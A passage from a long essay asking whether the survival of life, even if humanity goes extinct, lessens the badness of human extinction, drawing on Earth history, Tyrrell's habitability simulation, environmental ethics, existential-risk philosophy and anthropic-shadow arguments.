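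One of his cases is the rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria, which use sunlight to split water, release oxygen as waste. At first iron and volcanic gases absorbed it, but eventually it built up in the air. Oxygen damages cells that have no protection against it, and most microbes then probably had little.

There is strong evidence that life caused the rise in oxygen. No other process on Earth makes oxygen in such quantities, and a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only in air with almost no oxygen disappears from the rocks at about this time. The evidence that the rise in oxygen caused a mass extinction is much weaker. Microbes of that age left few identifiable fossils, so nobody can count the species before and after. Researchers infer the deaths from the fact that oxygen is toxic. Many microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep rock and animals'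 guts. Other cells evolved to use oxygen, which lets them get far more energy from their food, and nearly all animals now depend on it.

Ward's other famous case is Snowball Earth, when ice covered most or all of the planet. This happened twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago. Geologists are confident about the ice because glaciers left debris at sea level near what was then the equator. In a table of self-inflicted disasters, Rönn attributes these glaciations to new kinds of algae, which took carbon dioxide out of the air. When algae die and sink, mud can bury their carbon for millions of years. As the planet cools, ice spreads and reflects more sunlight, which cools it further.

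This could have happened, but carbon dioxide could also have fallen without algae. Rain might have removed it by dissolving large areas of fresh volcanic rock, or volcanoes might have released less of it for a time. In 2017 the geochemist Jochen Brocks and his colleagues reported that chemical traces of algae become abundant only in rocks formed between the two glaciations. If so, algae probably spread too late to explain the first glaciation, though they may have contributed to the second.

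The ocean scientist Toby Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, says that episodes of widespread ice may have come very close to killing all life. But he also cites evidence that algae lived through the later ones. Algae need light, so some places at the surface must have stayed habitable. Microbes around hot springs on the seabed or deep in the rock would have been safer still.

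Life almost certainly caused the rise of oxygen, but nobody knows how many species that killed. The ice was certainly severe, though the extent of life's role in causing it is unknown. The Late Ordovician and Late Devonian extinctions, which Algeo and Shen attribute to land plants, support Ward's view better, but neither came close to sterilising the planet.

### A simulation of 100,000 planets

Even if no species ever ruins the Earth, a change in climate could. The Sun has been growing brighter throughout Earth's history, and the air and sea hold very little carbon compared with the amounts that volcanoes and rocks exchange over geological time. Tyrrell cites a calculation that if carbon left the air and sea 25 per cent faster than it arrived, the oceans would freeze within a few million years. A similar imbalance in the other direction would boil them within tens of millions of years.

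Most Earth scientists explain the long run of mild climates by stabilising feedbacks, such as the weathering of rock. The other explanation is luck. If there are billions of planets, a few may stay habitable by chance, and only on those could anyone be around to wonder about it. Tyrrell built a simulation to see how the two might combine. It tracks one quantity, a planet's surface temperature T, with the equation

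dT/dt = f(T) + φt

The function f(T) gives the rate at which all the planet's feedbacks together warm or cool it at each temperature. Tyrrell chose random values for it at between 2 and 20 temperatures from −10 °C to 60 °C, with warming and cooling equally likely. He counted a planet as habitable only while its temperature stayed in that range. The term φt is a slow push towards hotter or colder conditions, such as the warming from a brightening star.

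Each run covered three billion years and began at a random temperature. Random shocks represented asteroid impacts, huge eruptions and similar events. An average planet would undergo about 12,000 small shocks of around 2 °C, 220 medium ones of around 8 °C, and two or three large ones of around 32 °C.

He first tried some extreme designs, with milder shocks and no slow push. A planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs, while one with the best possible thermostat survived all 1,000. Then he generated 100,000 random planets and ran each 100 times, with different starting temperatures and shocks each time.

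Only about 1.45 per cent of the ten million runs succeeded. The successes came from 8,710 planets, about 9 per cent of the total, and only one planet succeeded in all 100 of its runs. If chance alone decided the outcome, every planet would have been equally likely to succeed, and about 77 per cent would have done so at least once. If feedbacks alone decided it, 1.45 per cent of planets would have succeeded every time and the rest never.

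Tyrrell also found that a planet that had survived once had, on average, a 39 per cent chance of surviving if its history started again. This is 27 times the rate for all runs, so a planet that survives is very likely to have unusually good feedbacks. But it would still fail more often than not. Tyrrell concludes that Earth's long habitability was probably not inevitable, and that different eruptions or impacts might have ended it.

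Tyrrell tried 37 variations on the model, and both chance and feedbacks mattered in all of them. But the success rates differed greatly between versions, so 39 per cent is not an estimate for the real Earth. Dave Waltham, a geologist who has written a book about Earth's good luck, told the Earth science magazine Eos that the result was partly built in, because Tyrrell gave his planets both luck and stability and then found that neither was enough alone. Waltham thinks the model still shows that the idea could work. The model also assumes no bias towards stability. If ordinary chemistry keeps temperatures stable on most wet, rocky planets, Earth needed less luck.

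Some life might also have survived on a planet that failed in the simulation. Tyrrell set the upper limit at 60 °C because he was interested in how intelligent life could evolve, and he notes that some microbes can grow at 122 °C. A 61 per cent chance of failure, spread evenly over three billion years, is about one in 32 million per century. So life could have been very lucky to last this long and still be in almost no danger from such shocks in the next thousand years.

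### The Gaian bottleneck

In *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (2016), the astrobiologists Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver think that most of the danger to life comes early. They see no obvious reason for life to be rare. Cowing (2025), in *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias*, puts the number of wet, rocky planets in the habitable zones of our galaxy's stars at tens of billions, and the chemical ingredients of life are common. Chopra and Lineweaver suggest that life may often start but hardly ever last.

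A young rocky planet is unstable. Asteroids bombard it. If it warms, more water evaporates and the vapor traps more heat, until the planet may lose its oceans to space. If it cools, spreading ice can freeze it over. Chopra and Lineweaver propose that conditions on most planets soon drift out of the habitable range, unless living things evolve quickly enough to influence greenhouse gases and the amount of sunlight the surface reflects. They call this hurdle the Gaian bottleneck. Life on Earth got through it in the first billion years or so, but they suggest that almost everywhere else life arose, it went extinct early.

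This view is a postulate, and it depends on planets having little natural protection. Rock weathering can stabilize a planet's climate even without life, so lifeless planets may be more stable than the view's proponents suppose. Evidence from other worlds could help test the view. If life usually fails early, astronomers should find many old, rocky planets that have lost their water, and explorers on Mars might find fossils but nothing alive.

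The bottleneck makes extinction the usual fate of life in the universe, but it is good news for life on Earth, which passed it billions of years ago. Rönn's black balls, by contrast, could turn up at any time. Bostrom wrote that finding independent life on Mars would be terrible news, because it would suggest that life starts easily and that the great obstacle to advanced civilisations lies ahead of us. Chopra and Lineweaver reply that extinct Martian life would not be bad news, since it might have failed to get through the bottleneck.

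### How disasters could leave a steadier planet

In *Selection for Gaia across Multiple Scales* (2018), the Earth system scientist Timothy Lenton and his colleagues offer an explanation for why life hasn't upset its own environment more often. Their explanation doesn't require planets to compete or reproduce. Suppose a new form of life makes the climate unstable. Many species die, perhaps including the one that caused the trouble, and the survivors form new ecosystems. If these are also destabilising, they don't last either. This continues until a new arrangement happens to keep conditions fairly steady, which allows it to last. Lenton and his colleagues call this process sequential selection.

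A system that lasts also has more time to acquire other features that help it last, such as better recycling of nutrients. Lenton and colleagues call this "selection by survival alone". It could explain how the Earth came to regulate itself even though it has no parents or offspring.

*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) uses a computer model of life and climate to explore a related idea, sequential selection with memory. Some of what evolves in one period carries over into the next, so life doesn't start from nothing after each upheaval. In the model, species tended to regulate the temperature, although the system sometimes jumped from one stable state to another. Conditions for life held steady or improved on average across many simulated planets.

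Sequential selection is a good reply to Ward. A planet that has been through several self-inflicted disasters may be safer than one that has been through none, because the worst arrangements have already failed. But the process works only if something survives each disaster, and whether one kills everything early on is partly a matter of luck. Sequential selection also doesn't protect particular species, because it works through their extinction.

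When a reader asked for the best arguments against his hypothesis, Rönn himself accepted that a kamikaze mutant would find it hard to kill all life if life is diverse enough. He added that, as long as something survives, ecosystems should settle down again according to the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of how competing populations grow.

The first point is stronger. Oxygen was a poison to some microbes and a resource for others, and *Paenibacillus* could survive its own acid when the right neighbour was present. To end all life, a mutant would have to ruin every habitat that microbes occupy, and different organisms thrive in each. The equations are less reassuring. With four or more competing species, they can produce endless irregular fluctuations. They also usually treat the environment as fixed, although Rönn fears that it will be ruined.

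Variety would have protected life much less at the beginning. If all life was confined to a few springs on the seabed, as Rönn imagines, one virus or one poisonous waste product might have ended it. His hypothesis is therefore most plausible for the same early period in which Chopra and Lineweaver place their bottleneck.

### Counting the ways to fail

Another argument for fragility doesn't depend on any particular mutant or disaster. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an essay about why civilisations might tend to go extinct, points out that a complex system has far more broken arrangements than working ones. For example, only a tiny fraction of the ways to put together the parts of a watch give one that tells the time. So a system should drift out of its small set of working states unless some powerful mechanism keeps it there.

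The numbers in this argument are right. Each base can be any of four kinds, so the number of possible genomes as long as that of *E. coli* has about 2.8 million digits, and nearly all of those genomes would be useless. But bacteria copy a genome that already works rather than picking one at random. They make very few errors, and most of the harmful ones disappear because the cells that carry them leave fewer descendants. Whether a system survives depends on how it moves from one state to the next. For example, a marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom, even though the bottom is only a tiny part of the space it could occupy.

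One reader of the essay made much the same objection, arguing that mosquitoes are complex too, so by this logic it should be very easy to wipe them all out, but people have been trying for a long time and have failed. Another pointed out that although observers are bound to find that they have survived, this doesn't explain why so many other animals have lasted for millions of years.

Mosquitoes are a favourable example because they are numerous, widespread and quick to breed. The dodo was also a complex working system, and it disappeared within about a century of people settling on its island. The essay accepts that evolution gave bodies elaborate controls that keep them alive, but argues that civilisations have nothing as good, because selection improves defences only against dangers that are common and usually survivable. Immune systems evolved because infections are frequent and many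 animals recover from them. The reader who mentioned other animals replied that bodies, nations and species are being destroyed all the time, so there is always pressure to become more durable. That pressure works where there are many competitors and some survive each loss. There is only one biosphere, so a disaster that killed everything in it would leave no survivors to inherit a better defence.

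## The view that the survival of life is not what matters

Rönn and Margulis disagree about whether life will last. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould was sure that it would, but he thought it was a mistake to take comfort from this. He explained why in "The Golden Rule", a 1990 essay for the magazine *Natural History*.

The essay concerns a rare red squirrel that lives on Mount Graham in Arizona, where astronomers wanted to build telescopes. Some defenders of development argued that extinction is part of the natural order, and they cited palaeontologists in support. *The Golden Rule*, a blog post by bending_sickle, reproduces many of the essay's main passages. In them, Gould agrees with the developers that all species eventually die out and that life rebuilds its diversity after a mass extinction, often with new kinds of creature. He objects to how the developers use these facts,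 which he calls a failure to understand scale.

### Gould's argument about time

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After a great mass extinction, life can take 10 million years or more to recover its diversity.
2. Few species last that long, so humanity will probably be gone before the recovery is complete.
3. The things people care about, such as their own lives, their children and the suffering of others, exist on a scale of years and centuries.
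4. So life's ability to recover is no reason to accept an extinction now.

Ten million years is more than thirty times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, or about 400,000 human generations. Gould adds that everyone dies in the end, but nobody takes this as a reason to leave a child's easily curable infection untreated.

Gould accepted that life is resilient. *The Scale of Our Ecological Crisis*, by the sociologist John Bellamy Foster, quotes him as saying that all the world's nuclear weapons have one ten-thousandth of the power of the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs, and that people "can barely dent bacterial diversity". The planet would recover from a nuclear war, but the war would kill and maim billions of people and destroy their culture.

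Gould asks what significance a distant recovery could have "to us", and the argument depends on those two words. It shows that the recovery can't help anyone who suffers in the catastrophe, but not that the recovery is worthless. Suppose that 10 million years after a disaster the Earth again has forests, and animals that enjoy their lives. If those lives are good at all, they are no less good for happening so much later. Someone who knew that no human would see that future would still have a reason to choose it over a permanently dead planet.

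The recovery still doesn't make up for the loss. If a couple lose a child and later have another, the second child's life is a good thing, but it does nothing for the first child. Likewise, animals that evolve after a mass extinction do nothing for those that died in it.

Gould's third step requires only that people's concern for themselves and those close to them, which he calls "legitimately parochial", is reasonable, whatever else may matter. He doesn't need to claim that distance in time is enough to make things unimportant. If it were, the recovering forests would be unimportant, but so would humanity's own far future and most of what worries Bostrom.

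In *Extinction in the Anthropocene*, the anthropologist Craig Ritchie (2022) considers extinction on two time scales. He writes that humans are now wiping out many forms of life, but that over millions of years these losses are one more crisis among many, and human activity may even lead to more species than the Earth has ever had. He concludes that extinction is a matter of ethics as well as of time. This seems right, since people can learn from the geological record how long a recovery takes, but not whether they should be willing to wait for it.

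Some writers have treated the planet's toughness as something close to reassurance about people. Foster was replying to the geographer David Harvey, who had written that it is physically impossible for humans to destroy the Earth, and that the worst they can do is make life less comfortable for their own species. Harvey was discussing environmental damage, not every threat to humanity, and he did not argue from life's four-billion-year record. He was right about the planet, but his claim that people risk only discomfort is doubtful, because the Earth could stay physically intact and still become a place where people can't live.

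Foster thinks it is fair to call the planet "vulnerable" in this human sense. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, advises against such language. It makes the same distinction as Gould and adds that life has probably not lost any basic chemical invention, such as photosynthesis, in 4 billion years. It warns that false claims about a dying planet give opponents an easy target and encourage people to focus on preventing change when helping the poor adapt might do more good.

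### Why the definition is about potential

Gould's catastrophe is bad mainly because it harms people alive at the time. Bostrom also counts those who would have lived later. In his 2002 paper, he describes existential disasters as harming civilisation "for all time to come". He adds that if the welfare of future generations counts, the harm is larger by a factor that depends on how much people discount the future.

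The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known case for this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because humanity could recover from the smaller war and go on for a very long time. He thought most people would take the opposite view.

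Counting deaths alone would hide this. The total war kills only about 1 per cent more people than the smaller one. To see what else it destroys, take the figures in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom's 2013 essay, which supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. If each lives for a century, the number of future lives is

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶.

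With about 8 billion people alive today, extinction would prevent more than a million lives for every person it killed.

Existential risk is defined by lost potential because a disaster can end humanity's future even if life survives. If only microbes remained, all the time that humanity might have used would still be there, but no one would be left to use it. A definition based on deaths would rank that disaster only slightly above a war that humanity could survive.

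Some philosophers reject Parfit's reasoning because they hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who never exist lose nothing. On their view, extinction is bad because it kills people and ruins what they were trying to achieve, and the missing 10¹⁶ lives make it little or no worse. The survival of microbes is no more consoling on this view. It wouldn't benefit the people who died, and a philosopher who gives no weight to the loss of future people has no obvious reason to care whether bacteria survive.

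Bostrom's definition also leaves open whether every existential catastrophe is a tragedy. Someone who thought a planet of microbes was as good as any other future would have to agree that an existential catastrophe had happened there, but could see nothing to regret. To answer that person, a philosopher has to say what makes a future worth having.

### The claim that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that very few possible futures are good. His main worry is a powerful artificial intelligence with the wrong goals, but his claim is more general. Any future, he says, "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including the standards by which people revise their morals.

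His best example is boredom. A mind that had almost every human value but never got bored might work out which single experience is best and then replay it until the end of time. Each moment would score highly by all the mind's standards, yet most people would think nearly everything worthwhile had gone.

Yudkowsky thinks that some ingredients of a good future behave more like the factors of a product than the terms of a sum. Suppose that a good future has ten ingredients, each with a score of 1, and that one score falls to 0. If the future's value is the sum of the scores, nine-tenths of it remains, but if it is their product, nothing remains. He says that more than one kind of loss would destroy all the value, but he doesn't say that every kind would.

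The main objection is that these ingredients may not be unique to humans. An animal that did the same thing forever would miss better food and safer places to sleep, so evolution should produce something like boredom wherever intelligence appears. Many mammals and birds do seem curious and playful. Yudkowsky replies that usefulness explains only a limited amount of exploring. A mind that wanted to reach its goals efficiently would explore only as long as that helped, then settle on the best option it had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of their evolution. His argument shows that a mind could do without human boredom, but not how often evolved minds would, and the only examples we have come from Earth.

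Another complaint is that Yudkowsky judges every future by human standards, so other kinds of future are bound to rate poorly. He answers that the wish for a universe full of strange and varied beings is itself a human value, and that nobody will create such a universe by accident. This explains why people should act on the values they have, but it does not prove that a being with different values would be wrong.

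His argument is weakest on the point that would matter most to a defender of wild nature. He writes that valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them. But an otter's enjoyment of play, if otters do enjoy it, came from natural selection, which values nothing. He acknowledges that human morality did too. The danger he describes comes from a mind powerful enough to remake the world for one purpose, and a planet of forests and animals has no such mind.

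A planet with only microbes is different, because presumably nothing there feels anything. Yudkowsky writes that a universe without anyone to witness it "might as well not be". If he is right, the microbes' survival would not make up for anything that human extinction would destroy. But this conclusion requires only that nothing is good unless a conscious being experiences it, which many people who doubt that value is fragile would accept.

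### Philosophers who value life itself

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, challenged that premise in *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* He asked his audience to imagine the last man on Earth after a general collapse. Before he dies, the man destroys every animal and plant he can, painlessly if possible. If people may do whatever they like as long as they don't harm others or do themselves lasting damage, he has done nothing wrong, because there is no one else to harm. Routley thought the man's actions were obviously wrong, and concluded that Western ethics had left something out.

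Another version has many last people, all left infertile by radiation. They kill off the wild animals and fish and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations. This version removes any suspicion that the last man seems bad only because he is a solitary madman.

One can share Routley's reaction without adopting his conclusion. The animals may be conscious, in which case the last man cuts short lives that mattered to them. Thomas Hill, in *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (1983), suggested that people who are uneasy about the destruction of nature should ask what sort of person would do it. On that approach, the last man may show a lack of humility even if what he destroys has no value of its own.

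Both replies become easier to test if the last man has only bacteria left to kill. Suppose he boils the last pond that contains any, leaving the Earth sterile. Some people will still feel that he shouldn't have done it, but probably fewer, and less strongly. They are the people who value microbes for their own sake. Even for them, the example supports only a modest conclusion about human extinction, because humanity is already finished in Routley's story and the choice is between a living planet without people and a dead one. The example gives a reason to be glad that microbes survive, but it doesn't show how much of humanity's loss they offset.

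In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the American philosopher Paul Taylor set out a full theory of biocentrism, the position that all living things count morally. He held that every organism is a "teleological center of life", meaning that it has a good of its own and its activities tend towards that good. An oak can thrive or sicken although it feels nothing. Taylor argued that all living things have equal inherent worth and that humans have no grounds for thinking themselves superior. In a 1981 article he remarked that the rest of the community of life would most likely respond with a hearty "Good riddance!" if humanity disappeared.

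On Taylor's view, the survival of other life would not make up for a violent end to humanity, even if the planet's other inhabitants were better off without us. He gives worth to individual organisms, including humans. A catastrophe that killed 8 billion people would wrong or destroy 8 billion beings with inherent worth, and a bacterium that flourished afterwards would not compensate any of them. If the disaster left only microbes, it would also have killed every animal, plant and fungus. But if people gradually died out because they chose not to have children, nobody would have been killed, and Taylor's theory would give little reason to object.

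The answer would be very different if someone gave every organism equal worth and added it all up. The Earth has something like 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single cells, more than 10²⁰ for every human being, so humanity would make up almost none of the total. Taylor does not add up worth in this way, and few people could live by the result, since washing one's hands kills a great many bacteria.

### Rolston on life and mind

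Holmes Rolston, another American philosopher, put more weight on lineages and whole ecosystems than on individual organisms. *Rights and Responsibilities on the Home Planet* (Rolston 1993) argues for respecting the whole planet. It names life and mind as Earth's "two great marvels" and calls life the most valuable phenomenon. He thinks moral concern belongs at the level that survives. Individuals die while their species continues, species depend on ecosystems, and ecosystems depend on the planet. He therefore thinks that protecting a species is more important than protecting any one of its members, and that ending the stream of life on Earth would be the most destructive event possible.

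So Rolston has a reason to prefer a microbial planet to a sterile one. He values the Earth partly because it was able to produce everything else of value in its history, and he can also say that a microbial planet keeps some of that creative power. But the disaster would have ended nearly all the species lines he wants to protect and left only microbial ecosystems.

It would also have ended mind as he understands it. Rolston (2022), in *We Humans Are the Worst and the Best and …*, describes an abrupt change when human ancestors became able to pass ideas from one mind to another. A chimpanzee can see that another chimpanzee knows where the bananas are, but a human can teach another human Pythagoras' theorem. Rolston also thinks humans are the only species on Earth capable of moral reflection, though much of the article describes massacres and he considers humans both the worst and the best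 of species. Some biologists would draw the line between humans and other apes less sharply, but no one would put bacteria on the human side of it.

Rolston's view gives limited comfort. Life is the more basic of the two marvels, because minds and cultures need it. *The Home Planet*, a chapter in which he criticises plans to manage the whole Earth, presents culture as something new that grew out of nature and will always need nature's support. Life can be more important than minds and cultures in this sense and still be a poor substitute for them.

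### Mautner and the continuation of life

The chemist Michael Mautner comes closest to saying that the survival of life as such is what matters. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), he sets out what he calls biotic ethics, which values the basic pattern that all known organisms share, in which genes carry the instructions for proteins and proteins copy the genes. He argues that because humans belong to life, their purpose is to protect and spread it.

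Bacteria have this pattern as fully as people do. If the pattern were the only thing of value, and all that mattered was whether it continued somewhere, the survival of microbes would fully make up for human extinction, at least for as long as the microbes lasted. The missing premise of the persistence argument is true only on this position.

Mautner's position is hard to defend in so pure a form. The molecular pattern explains how living things continue, but that doesn't give us a reason to want them to. Mautner appeals to the fact that humans belong to life, but people also belong to larger groups, such as carbon-based objects, and smaller ones, such as families. He would need to explain why belonging to life gives people their purpose and belonging to these other groups doesn't. His position also implies that a bacterium is part of the pattern that matters most, while a conscious being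 with a different chemistry is not.

Mautner's ethics don't make him less worried about human extinction, because he wants life to expand as well as continue, and bacteria can't build spacecraft to spread it.

### Why life may need people

The persistence argument treats human extinction as a small matter because life would go on. Mautner's concern for life leads to nearly the opposite conclusion:

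1. The continuation of life is valuable in itself.
2. Life that stays on Earth will end when the brightening Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, perhaps in about a billion years.
3. Only a technological species is likely to be able to carry life to other stars, or otherwise save it.
4. Humans are the only such species known.
5. So human extinction would be a serious threat to the long-term survival of life.

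Some invented numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose that life without humans would last another billion years, and that life spread among the stars would last a thousand billion, which is plausible because the smallest stars shine for trillions of years. Let q be the chance that humans spread life in this way, and s the chance that they sterilise the Earth soon instead. With humans, the expected future of life, in billions of years, is

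1,000q + (1 − q − s) = 1 + 999q − s.

If q is 1 per cent and s is negligible, life's expected future is about 11 billion years, compared with 1 billion if humans die out. Even if q is only 1 in 10,000, humans lengthen life's expected future as long as the chance that they sterilise the planet is below about 10 per cent.

Nearly all of that expected future comes from one unlikely outcome, and many people distrust decisions that rest on small chances of enormous results. The third step is also questionable. Asteroid impacts throw rocks off planets, and pieces of Mars have landed on Earth, so microbes might travel between neighbouring worlds without help, though a journey between stars would take far longer and is much less likely to succeed. If another technological species evolved after humans, it might spread life in their place.

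Gould would have disliked the argument's tone. According to bending_sickle, he wrote that humans are "stewards of nothing" and have almost no power over the Earth on a geological time scale. That is a fair reply to people who think the planet needs daily care. It is less convincing here, because the Earth can recover from asteroids but not from the loss of its oceans. If humans ever took life to another star, they would have made a difference even on that time scale.

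Anyone who cares about people will find it unsatisfying to value humanity only as a means of keeping life going. Mautner has proposed using thin sails, pushed by sunlight, to send capsules of microbes to young planetary systems. If life's continuation were all that mattered, humanity would have finished its work once microbes from enough capsules had taken hold, and could then disappear without much loss. The argument gives someone who values only life a strong reason to prevent human extinction for now, but no reason to value human beings for their own sake.

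### The objection from suffering

Spreading life may also spread pain. In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022), the philosopher Gary O'Brien argues that if microbes sent to a lifeless planet eventually evolved into animals, the result could be very bad, judging by the lives of wild animals on Earth.

Many animals produce far more offspring than survive to adulthood. A large female cod can release several million eggs in a season, but if the population stays the same size, on average only about two of the eggs she lays in her lifetime will grow up to replace her and a mate. The rest die young, mostly from starvation or being eaten. If the young can suffer, and if their brief lives contain more suffering than pleasure, most animal lives may be worse than no life at all. Life on a seeded planet might continue this way for hundreds of millions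 of years with nobody there to help.

Each of these conditions is uncertain. A cod egg almost certainly feels nothing, and scientists do not know how early a young fish begins to feel pain, or whether insects ever do. A quick death may involve little suffering. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh the pleasures of an animal's life against its pains. Oskari Sivula concludes in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (2022) that seeding planets might be extremely good or extremely bad, depending partly on which theory of value is correct. Mautner could accept that animals would suffer and still think that a living universe was better than a dead one, but he would have to defend that view to someone who gives suffering the most weight.

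The objection applies most strongly to sending out microbes and leaving them to evolve. People who settled other planets could choose which species to take, or take none that suffer. They could also respond if they found they had made a mistake.

If most wild animals have bad lives, it is not comforting that nature might flourish on Earth for millions of years after humanity has gone. A planet where nothing more complex than a microbe survived might be better than one full of animals. Some people would take this as an argument for letting all sentient life end. But humans are the only creatures known to have tried to reduce the suffering of other species, for example by vaccinating foxes against rabies. If humans died out, nobody would be left to try to help the surviving animals.

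## What four billion years of survival can tell us

Anyone who values life for its own sake still needs to know whether it will last. According to the persistence argument, we can infer that it will from its survival so far. The strength of that inference depends on what we can rule out from the record.

Suppose that disasters able to sterilise the Earth happen at random, at a constant average rate λ. The chance that life gets through a time t without one is

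e^(−λt).

If λ is 0.01 per billion years, such a disaster comes once every 100 billion years on average, and life had a 0.96 chance of lasting 4 billion years. If λ is 1 per billion years, the chance was only 0.018. Life's survival is about 52 times as probable at the lower rate, so it favours that rate by about 52 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should end up about 98 per cent sure of the lower one.

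If sterilisations happened once every 100 million years on average, life would have had about a 4 in a billion billion chance of lasting this long. But its survival gives us little evidence for distinguishing between low rates, since cutting λ from 0.01 to 0.001 per billion years raises the chance of survival only from 0.96 to 0.996. Even a rate of 1 per billion years implies a risk of just one in ten million per century.

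### If only survivors can ask

If only survivors can ask how dangerous their planet is, all of them will find an unbroken record of survival, whatever the true rate of events that end all life. The evidence then has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and the odds of 52 to 1 fall to 1 to 1. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain histories leave anyone to observe them.

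Rönn's isolated rooms show how badly a survivor's evidence might mislead. He imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem, in which a "kamikaze gene" keeps appearing and makes its bearers use up everything. After 126 generations only one room has anything alive in it. Rönn says that a sixth of the population is born with the gene in each generation, which doesn't settle how many rooms fail, but his numbers work if each room has a one-in-six chance of failing per generation:

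10¹⁰ × (5/6)¹²⁶ ≈ 1.

The people in the last room know that their ancestors survived 126 generations. By the ordinary calculation, they could be 95 per cent confident that the risk of extinction is below about 2.4 per cent per generation. The actual risk is 17 per cent, so they will probably die out within four generations.

*Self-Terminating Biospheres* (Scharf, 2020) raises the same doubt about real planets. Scharf writes that we have little way of knowing whether life's four-billion-year run on Earth is typical or an outlier. He suggests that living things may regulate themselves well inside a cell or a small habitat, but much less reliably once they fill a whole planet and their waste starts to change its air and climate. If life starts often and often ends itself in this way, life on most living planets should be very young, even where the planet is old. Astronomers might one day be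 able to check that, which isn't possible with Earth's record alone.

Some people take the selection effect much further. *Existential Threats* (2023), a post on a personal blog, states, "We cannot draw conclusions about the likelihood of existential events by observing the past." On this view, we can learn nothing about the chance of another impact like the one that ended the age of dinosaurs from the 66 million years since it happened. But we can also study asteroid craters on the Moon and Mars, where an impact would not have prevented us from existing.

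### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies the selection effect to disasters that might kill everyone but don't always do so. Scientists estimate the risks from asteroid impacts, huge eruptions and nearby exploding stars from how often these have happened. Ćirković and colleagues argue that such estimates are systematically too low, because nobody survives the worst histories to count their disasters. They call these missing histories the anthropic shadow.

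An earlier paper has a small model that shows where the bias is supposed to come from. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, considers one disaster, such as an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. Let P be the chance that it happens in some period, and Q the chance that people survive it if it does. The chance that survivors find the disaster in their past is

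PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

In his example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have the eruption, and observers survive on only 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 with observers, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković treats this ratio as a measure of overconfidence, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

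If the shadow is real, large recent disasters should be missing from the record, while equally large ancient ones can appear because life has had time to recover. Ćirković and colleagues looked for this gap in a plot of impact craters by size and age. In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, an online discussion of their paper, a reader replotted a crater database and found an impact in the part of the graph that should have been empty. Only the period since the dinosaurs showed a sign of a shadow, and it was faint. Another reader pointed out that the impact records of the Moon and Mars don't suggest a strong bias in the Earth's. These checks were informal, and there are very few large craters to test the idea with.

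### The case against the shadow

A game of Russian roulette casts doubt on the anthropic shadow. Suppose a player picks at random between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single bullet and the other with five. She pulls the trigger and lives. She could never have observed her own death, but she should still think, at odds of 5 to 1, that she has the safer gun. A commenter on *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay that defends the ordinary way of estimating risks, argues that anyone who accepts this reasoning about the gun must also accept it about catastrophes.

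The philosopher Teruji Thomas develops this reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that survivors tend to come from planets that had unusually few eruptions for their level of risk. But survival is also evidence that the risk is low, because dangerous planets have few survivors. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel, so the frequency of eruptions over a long record is a good guide to the true risk.

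To see the cancellation, suppose there are a million planets where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, and a million where it is 1 in 2. Nine out of ten eruptions kill everything. The table shows what is left after 11 periods.

| | Chance of eruption 1 in 11 | Chance of eruption 1 in 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Life survives | 391,000 | 1,390 | 281 to 1 |
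| Life survives, with exactly one eruption on record | 38,600 | 537 | 72 to 1 |

Among survivors, 39 per cent of those on the dangerous planets have a record of one eruption in 11 periods, compared with 10 per cent of those on the safer ones. Taken alone, this difference would make the dangerous rate look more likely, and it is the source of the factor of 5.5. But so few dangerous planets still have life that an observer with this record is 72 times as likely to be on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. If a coin lands heads once in 11 tosses, the result favours a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by the same 72 to 1.

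Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect. People make it when they test positive for a very rare disease and forget that nearly everyone who tests positive is healthy.

He also asks whether it matters that Earth's inhabitants couldn't have observed their own extinction. Suppose Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and has watched the Earth throughout its history. She could have seen life on Earth end, so nobody would tell her to ignore its survival. Suppose also that Jack, on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about both planets. He knows only one thing she doesn't, which is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about volcanoes. So if Jill should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare, Jack should too.

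### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Another of Thomas's examples shows what the two sides disagree about. David finds ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because he could probably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be very good evidence. People who believe in the shadow think that finding oneself on a living planet is like David's search for centenarians, because only survivors could be in the sample.

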